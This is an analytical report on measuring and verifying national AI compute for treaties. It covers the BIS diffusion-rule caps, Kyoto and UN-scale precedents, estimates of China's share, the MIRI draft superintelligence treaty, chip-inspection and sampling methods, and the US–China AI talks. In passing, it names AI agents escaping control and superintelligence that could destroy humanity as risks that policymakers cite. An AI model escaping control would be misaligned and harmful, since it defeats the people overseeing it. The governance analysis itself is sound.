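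| Route into a middle-group country | Limit | In H100s | Counted towards the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP per country, 2025–2027 | 50,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary licence, after an agreement with Washington | up to 1,580 million TPP per country | 100,000 | Yes |
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 | No |
| Approved company, "national" status | 633 million TPP per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
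| Approved company from the favoured group, "universal" status | 7% of the company's AI compute in any one country | depends on the company | No |

Approved companies had to meet strict security standards and report their chips to BIS twice a year. Google, with about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, could have put 350,000 of them in a single middle-group country, seven times the cap of 50,000. The cap thus applied only to buyers that the United States had not vetted, and a country's total could have been many times higher.

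BIS evidently knew that fixed numbers go out of date. The allowance for a company with national status grew eightfold in two years, or about 2.8-fold a year, which is close to the growth of the world stock of AI chips. The rule also restricted exports of the most advanced private models, but it exempted any model trained with less compute than would be needed to match the best published model, so the threshold would have risen as published models improved. Only the country cap did not change. BIS wanted to give the industry three years of predictability and declined to set any figure for later years.

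### Objections and repeal

The list split the European Union, with ten members in the favoured group and 17 in the middle, although goods move freely between all of them. The European Commission objected on the day BIS released the rule, arguing that selling chips to the whole EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the American analyst Harithas (2025) predicted that Poland and the Baltic states would feel slighted. Their resentment would be understandable, since they are NATO members on Russia's border and were put in the same group as Saudi Arabia.

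A middle-group state could double its cap by giving the US government assurances about export controls and security. It could join the favoured group only if BIS amended the regulation, and it had no procedure for requesting an amendment.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported on 8 May that Donald Trump's new government intended to replace the rule with something simpler. On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, partly because it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS also told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The formal repeal came eighteen months later, in November 2026, as part of the rule on remote access to chips, according to WilmerHale.

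### How 50,000 H100s aged

The share of the world stock that a fixed cap represents after t years is

cap / (initial stock × g^t),

where g is the yearly growth of the stock. Working back from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 at Epoch's 3.3-fold yearly growth, the world had about 6.1 million a year earlier. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 for that rate, which puts the earlier stock between 4.9 and 7.4 million. The last two rows of the table assume 2.6-fold growth from the end of 2025, as before.

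| Date | World stock (H100e) | 50,000 H100s as a share |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 6.1 million | 0.8% |
| End of 2025 | 20 million | 0.25% |
| Early December 2026 | about 48 million | 0.1% |
| End of 2027 | about 135 million | 0.04% |

Over the rule's three years, the cap would have shrunk to about a twentieth of its original share. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in the stock is slowing, though they are not statistically significant. Even if the stock only doubled in 2027, the cap would equal 0.05% of it at the end of that year.

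The cap was already modest when BIS published it, since Colossus 1 had twice as many H100e in September 2024. Since the end of 2024, the Nusajaya data centre in Malaysia has added about 550,000 H100e, eleven times the national cap. The 35,000 GB300 chips that the Emirati company G42 may buy total about 1,890 million TPP. This exceeds even the doubled cap, though it would just have fitted within the allowance for an approved company in early 2026.

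That calculation uses the figures in National Law Review (2026), which puts Nvidia's B300, the processor in these systems, at 54,000 TPP. About 14,600 B300s would fill the cap, but by Epoch's measure they equal only about 37,000 H100e rather than 50,000. This is probably because the B300 is unusually fast with 4-bit numbers, which counts toward TPP but not toward H100e. A country that bought the newest chips would therefore have reached its limit with a quarter less compute, by Epoch's measure, than one that bought H100s.

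Measured by what a state can build, the same cap loosens over time. BIS intended it to let middle-group states develop "any AI models short of the frontier". On the earlier assumptions, 50,000 H100s can perform about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If training efficiency tripled each year, the same run in late 2027 would be equivalent to a run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP using early-2025 methods, or eight times the compute used for Grok 4.

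Over time, a fixed cap therefore restricts a state's place in the AI industry more tightly but does less to keep the state from reaching a particular dangerous capability. Setting the cap as a share of the world stock would fix only the first problem. At a constant 0.8%, each middle-group country could have had about 1.1 million H100e by the end of 2027. Every state's allowance would then grow at the pace of whoever was building fastest, which negotiators worried about AI are unlikely to want.

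### Kyoto: a list that hardly moved

The best-known fixed list in a treaty is Annex B of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. It limited the 2008 to 2012 greenhouse-gas emissions of most of the industrialised countries listed in Annex I of the 1992 UN climate convention. Each limit was a percentage of the country's emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The United States was to cut its emissions by 7%, while Iceland could increase its own by 10%. Countries outside Annex B had no numerical limit.

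With a fixed list, each government knew its duty more than a decade ahead, and nobody had to agree on new statistics before the duty applied. But China never had a limit under the protocol, even though its share of the world's carbon dioxide emissions rose from about a tenth in 1990 to more than a quarter in 2012. South Korea also stayed off the list, even after it joined the OECD, a group of rich economies, in 1996.

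The amendment rules made this hard to correct. Parties could change a country's entry in Annex B only with its written consent, so they could not add China against its will. Belarus asked for a limit, and the parties approved the amendment in 2006, but too few of them ratified it for it to take effect. The amendment that set limits for 2013 to 2020 did not enter into force until 31 December 2020.

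Emissions change more slowly than the stock of AI chips. If the world stock grows 2.6-fold a year, chips installed before a list was drawn up make up only about 6% of the stock three years later. A fixed list for AI would need to lapse on a set date unless the parties renewed it. The parties would also need to decide changes by vote, without a veto for the state concerned, which few powerful states would accept.

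### The UN scale: shares recalculated every three years

The United Nations divides its regular budget by a scale of assessments that the General Assembly revises every three years. The calculation starts from each state's share of world national income, averaged over the latest three years and the latest six years with data. It then reduces the shares of heavily indebted and poorer countries. No state pays less than 0.001% or more than 22%, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01%.

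In the UN scale of assessments for 2025–2027, the United States pays the maximum of 22%, China 20.004% and Japan 6.930%. China paid 12.005% in 2019–2021 and 15.254% in 2022–2024. The formula raised China's share as its economy grew, so nobody had to negotiate moving it to a different category. Governments still contest the formula's details at each revision, but they start from a common set of figures.

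The averaging would be far too slow for AI. The current scale uses income data from 2017 to 2022, a period almost entirely before the release of ChatGPT. A treaty that used the same years would base a state's duties in 2027 on the chips it had during that period.

Under the ceiling, the United States and China would each carry 22% of the duties, although the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%. The formula would pass America's excess on to everyone else, leaving the remaining states with 56% of the duties and only 18% of the compute. A ceiling makes no sense for a measure of risk, though it can be reasonable for a budget, where members may not want to depend on one payer. A floor is easier to defend. Every state could have a minimum duty to report large chip imports, since smugglers may route chips even through a state that has few of its own.

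### China and a line at 12%

Suppose a treaty imposed heavier duties on any state with more than 12% of the world's AI compute. China would be above that threshold on the supercomputer list of March 2025, which gives it a share of about 15%. Its share is about 10% in Epoch AI's import data, published in October 2026, so it would seem to qualify for lighter duties a year and a half later.

However, the method changed as well as the stock.

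| Estimate | China's share | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer list, March 2025, 16-bit speed | about 15% | Above |
| Supercomputer list, March 2025, H100e | about 10% | Below |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026, including rented chips | 14% | Above |
| Import records and domestic production since 2022 | about 10% | Below |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026, with an extrapolated world stock | 12–13% | At the line or just above |

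The first two rows describe the same chips on the same day. Using H100e would have put China below the line in March 2025, and the later figure would not have changed that. Excluding smuggled chips from ChinaTalk's April estimate would cut China's share from 14% to just under 12%, so whether they are counted could alone determine which side of the line China falls on.

Even an accurately measured fall in a state's share could mislead, because the share can fall while the state's own stock grows. The world stock was roughly 8 million H100e in March 2025 and 41 million in early October 2026. If China's share really did drop from 15% to 10% over that period, its own stock would have grown from about 1.2 million to 4.1 million. China would have moved to lighter duties after more than tripling its chips, because other states, mainly the United States, had bought even more. A treaty could prevent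 this by letting a state move to lighter duties only if its absolute stock had also stopped growing.

### Steadying the line

Negotiators can make such jumps rarer, though every remedy delays the response to a real change.

Averaging is the simplest option. The mean of 15% and 10% is 12.5%, which would keep China above the line for another period. With quarterly figures, the average of the last four would trail a steadily rising share by about four and a half months, which seems tolerable. But averaging only smooths out random errors, and the mean is meaningless if one figure uses 16-bit speed and the other H100e.

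A margin around the line prevents a state from moving back and forth. A state might enter the upper class when its share passed 14% and leave only when it fell below 9%. China would then have entered in 2025 and stayed. A state whose share rose by three points a year would reach 14% eight months after it passed 12%. Two states with equal shares could also have different duties for a while, because one state's share had risen into the margin and the other's had fallen into it. That is hard to justify to the state with the heavier duties. Even this margin doesn't cover the 9–24% range of ChinaTalk's April estimate. The UN once limited how much a state's assessment could change from one scale to the next, but the General Assembly phased the limits out by 2001.

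Freezing the method would have helped most in China's case. The parties would fix the unit, the data sources and the rule for rented and smuggled chips for a set period, and recalculate old shares whenever they changed any of these. There is a precedent in the Kyoto Protocol, whose parties counted a tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide throughout the first period, although scientists had raised the figure to 25 by 2007. They adopted the new value only for the second period. A frozen method for chips would become outdated faster. Epoch published its import data only in October 2026, and parties to a treaty with a three-year freeze might have had to ignore the data until 2028. Inspectors could publish shares under both methods in the meantime, which would at least warn states of a coming change.

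States would also want a right of appeal, which the UN scale provides through an expert committee that advises the General Assembly. Appeals could improve the data, because a government that disputed its figure would have to produce records of its chips. But if an appeal took six months, the world stock would grow by about 60% before it was decided. A state could also appeal just to delay its new duties, unless they applied while the case was pending.

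If quarterly figures appeared three months late, averaging added four and a half months and an appeal took six, a state would face heavier duties more than thirteen months after its share had crossed the line. By then the world stock would have almost tripled. A rule could instead impose the heavier duties on the basis of the latest quarter's figure, without waiting for an appeal, and lift them only after a full year below the line. Some states might lose money and some secrecy to wrongly imposed inspections, but inspections that start a year late may miss the training run they were meant to catch. The states nearest the line would bear most of the burden of such a rule and would probably oppose it.

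## A draft agreement on superintelligence, and what states could check

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed drafts of an AI treaty, and it gives nearly every state the same duties. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt could last for decades, until researchers know how to control such a system. The four authors, who belong to MIRI's Technical Governance Team, concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

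### Limits on runs and clusters

The draft sets limits on training in FLOP and limits on hardware in H100e.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any other training | above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Any training | below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
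| Keeping a cluster of AI chips | above 16 H100e | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the compute at which the ban begins, and the team counts between 50 and 100 models that had passed that point by mid-2025. On the assumptions used earlier, about 320 H100e could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in three months. The team chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because methods keep improving. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

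The draft's definitions would fix several faults in the existing counts. Developers would have to count operations at their 16-bit equivalent or in the format they used, whichever total is higher, so they could not lower the figure by switching formats. A cluster would also have to be registered if it had more memory than 16 H100s, which is 1,280 gigabytes. Fourteen of the H20 chips that Nvidia sold in China, with 96 gigabytes each, would exceed that threshold, although their combined speed is only about 2 H100e. Broken and retired chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction.

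The team set the registration threshold at 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, partly because few individuals own that many. At 8-bit speed and 50% utilisation, such a cluster would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. An unregistered cluster would therefore be too slow for a banned run, but only if training methods don't improve. If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, as the team assumes from past trends, the threshold would have to drop to about five chips after one year and two after two years. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, which the team admits is controversial and would normally be a bad idea.

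### Equal limits, unequal powers

Each state would have 120 days to bring its clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where available. The state would update it every 90 days. At 2.6-fold annual growth, the world stock increases by 27% in 90 days, so shares calculated from the register could be noticeably out of date just before an update. An international inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, would approve every transfer of AI chips and track new ones from the factory.

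A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The inspectorate could later order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

These rules would bind both the United States and Malta, but the United States would have far more power. It and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, where each could veto the inspectorate's decisions. Only council members would pay the regular budget. Member states could also differ in their access to chip-making equipment, because before any sale to a member, the council would have to judge the risk that the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. The draft has no metric for that risk. States outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor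 equipment.

The same limits would still burden some states more than others. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute, so it would have the most to register, and the team acknowledges that the country would give up its technological lead.

Scher and colleagues also argue against relying on shares. They say risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total. A hidden stock of 10,000 H100e, 0.05% of the world total at the end of 2025, could in three months perform thirty times as much computation as the largest training run the draft permits.

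### Treaties that put a number on each state

Other AI proposals that set a numerical threshold also tend to apply it to models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a compute threshold above which developers would have to undergo audits of their models, security and governance. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international body certify whole jurisdictions based on whether their regulation meets common standards. Under both plans, a state with more large developers would have more work to do, but neither uses a formula to set a state's obligations based on its compute.

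Older treaties did have such formulas. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for inventories, allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The negotiators agreed on a common unit, "standard displacement", which left out fuel, much as H100e leaves out memory. The ratios gave the largest fleets the largest allowances, whereas a treaty based on contribution to AI risk would give the largest contributors the heaviest duties. Japan came to resent its ratio and left the treaty system in 1936.

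The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a lighter regime that suspends most routine inspection duties for states with very little nuclear material, for example less than ten tonnes of natural uranium. An AI treaty could do the same for states whose total chips are too few to carry out any training run of concern. It would need an accurate count only for states near the threshold.

### What the European Union learns

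The European Union's AI Act shows how a government can obtain training figures from foreign companies without a treaty. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer may use any estimation method it believes is accurate to within 30%. By comparison, Epoch's best grade for an outside estimate allows for an error of a factor of 3.

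The duty covers any developer that puts its model on the European market. Of the 33 runs on Epoch's mid-2025 list, 31 belonged to developers outside the EU. The Commission may therefore have better figures for American training runs than any public database does. It still depends on what developers report, though it can demand documents and, since August 2026, impose fines.

Other governments would see little of this. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a listing does not reveal a model's FLOP, and officials must protect trade secrets. A company could also use a model internally for months before putting it on the market. A Chinese official could use the list to count American models, which would be roughly enough for a threshold count. But the official could not tell whether a model had exceeded the threshold by 10% or by a factor of fifty,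 and a share count requires that information.

### Six figures and who can check them

The table compares six figures that a treaty might use. The errors are those of current estimates by outsiders, and "consent" means the consent of the state being examined.

| Figure | Main evidence | Who holds it | Likely error | Consent needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model's training FLOP | Parameters, training tokens, chip-hours | Developer | A factor of 3 at best, about 31 at worst | Yes, except to count a published model's parameters |
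| Chips delivered | Sales accounts, customs records | Chipmakers and two customs services | Often a range of about two to one, wider for smuggled chips | Not for imports, if the seller's government helps; yes for home-made chips |
| Chips in place | Registers, serial numbers, inspections | Site operator | At Horinger, 53,000 to 107,000 H100e from doubt about occupancy alone | Yes |
| Site power | Satellite images, permits | Anyone with satellites | Usually within a factor of 1.4, once analysts have found the site | No |
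| Ownership | Company filings, purchase contracts | Owner and operator | All or nothing: the owner of Nusajaya's 584,000 H100e is unknown | Partly |
| Use by tenants | Rental contracts, operating logs | Operator and tenant | For Chinese rentals of American compute, 670,000 to about 9 million H100e | Yes |

Site power is the easiest of these measures to obtain without consent and the least informative about danger. Delivered chips are a better guide to what a state could do, but they do not show how the chips are being used. Training compute and use by tenants are more closely related to danger, but companies hold nearly all the records. Companies also hold the results of safety tests and information about how a model's files are protected, which would be more informative than any figure in the table.

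The pattern arises because outsiders can observe large physical objects, but most of the danger depends on what software the chips run and who controls it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) write that states might ideally restrict development based on whether an international body had approved a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe. They find this too hard to discuss given the field's present understanding, so they use a training compute threshold as a proxy.

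Models that anyone can download are a partial exception, because another state can check their capability more easily than their training compute. British and American government testers measured Kimi K3's hacking ability, and any state with enough chips could repeat the tests on its own copy. Outsiders can estimate K3's training compute only to within about a factor of three. But the strongest American models are not available for download, so such tests would reveal more about China than about the United States.

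### What access would add

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments may not sign an agreement unless they can check each other's compliance. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups the methods by the access they require. A state can use satellites and intelligence on its own, but it needs permission for inspections. A third group of methods works only if the chips have special features or the parties agree on rules for hardware.

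The MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100e is too low for states to rely on intelligence services alone. Scher and colleagues think these services could probably find data centres of about 10,000 H100e or more, which is over 600 times the threshold. They are unsure about 1,000 H100e and expect serious difficulty below 100. The inspectorate would therefore depend on each state's police, tax records and sales data, with foreign inspectors watching the search. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state determined to deceive the others could undermine that search.

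Once inspectors have a complete list of chips, sampling can save them much of the work. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory. Inspectors would later collect snapshots from a random selection of chips, and the developer would have to prove that a permitted training run had produced them. If a banned run used a fraction f of a state's chips, and inspectors examined n of them, the chance of finding at least one that took part is

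1 – (1 – f)^n.

In a state with 2.8 million equal chips, each counting as one H100e, a run the size of Grok 4's would occupy about 160,000 chips, or 5.7%, for three months. Inspectors would need to examine only 51 chips at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one used in the run. A run of 10^24 FLOP over the same period would need about 320 chips, and inspectors would have to examine about 26,000 for the same chance. Enforcing a low threshold through random checks would therefore take far more inspections than enforcing a high one. These figures hold only if the list of chips is complete and every chip used in the run has saved a snapshot.

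*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, designed so that one could fail without ruining the rest. The first relies on security features in the chips, the next two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and the last three on people, including whistleblowers. In one method, the operator declares what its chips have computed, and inspectors rerun a small part of that work to see whether the results match. Sensors can measure power use, and devices on the network can record the traffic between chips.

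With these methods, another state could check a company's claims about its training compute, and inspectors could tell training from inference. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of them. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that secure monitoring features in chips would take two to five years, and they know of no significant progress since then. Until such features exist, Scher and colleagues would rely on on-site inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. The IAEA monitors nuclear facilities in a similar way, with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals.

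Inspectors who can see that much can also learn military and commercial secrets. The draft forbids them to take data from a training site and allows less intrusive methods at sensitive sites such as military data centres. Governments may not sign without that exception, but it would leave the weakest checks at some of the sites that worry other states most.

Even a perfect register would not show whose compute it was, because the draft does not require it to list owners or tenants. A treaty that attributed compute to its users would need the register to list each large tenant and its parent company.

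### When the figure sets the duty

Under the MIRI draft, a state that declares another thousand chips takes on some paperwork and inspection, but its limits on training stay the same. It has a strong reason to hide chips only if it means to break the rules. If duties rose with the declared total, even states that meant to obey the training limits would want to declare fewer chips. A state with 10% of the world's chips that left out a fifth of them would cut its declared share to about 8%, and every other state's share would rise slightly.

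The others would then have a reason to challenge it, and some might exaggerate. Much of the argument would be about definitions, such as the unit, but agreeing on them would not guarantee honest figures. In the 1930s Japan declared its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, but the finished ships displaced considerably more.

States could also withdraw data that they or their companies now publish. Today's estimates depend on permits, local notices, interviews and company publicity, and often no treaty or law would require anyone to keep these public. Chinese supercomputer owners and American AI developers have already become more secretive, even without a treaty. Some sources would probably remain, because listed companies have to report their revenue to investors, exporting states have their own customs records, and satellites would still show large cooling plants. Most of these remaining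 sources concern hardware, so outsiders would lose most of what they know about training and use, which they already know least about.

Arms-control treaties offer a partial remedy. In SALT I and several later agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites and other instruments they used to check each other's compliance. An AI treaty could include the same promise and require states to keep publishing the kinds of records that were public when they signed. The publishing requirement would burden the United States more than China, because American permits already reveal much more.

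### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China, the two governments whose participation matters most, have begun to talk about AI, but apparently not about counting compute. They held a first dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that another round would follow by November. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping had also agreed on a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. Neither side specified which incidents would count or what information it would share, as the Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

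The topics made public so far concern accidents, misuse and testing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, has mentioned AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November he said he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. China's account, relayed in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, covers risks, benefits and the incident channel. None of these lists includes training FLOP, chip totals or a register of data centres.

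Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system of incident notices rather than comprehensive governance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. That threshold would presumably concern harm or unauthorised access rather than compute. But exchanging compute figures would need much the same arrangements, with companies reporting to their government and technical staff passing the information on.

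In *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next round of China–US talks on AI. Neither government seems to have published a result by early December. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article in the Chinese outlet Caixin, that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

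Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this promise. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. In early December, another meeting was days away, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

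Chips would be an especially difficult subject for these talks because the two governments are already in dispute over them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes friction over the new American limits on advanced chips. The newspaper's *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China had threatened countermeasures, although it promised more cooperation on AI in its summary of the meeting. A full Chinese register would show Washington how many chips had got past its export controls, and where they were, so China would have a reason to withhold the figures even if a treaty attached no duties to them. Methods for testing models would reveal less, which may be why Bessent expects to exchange those first.
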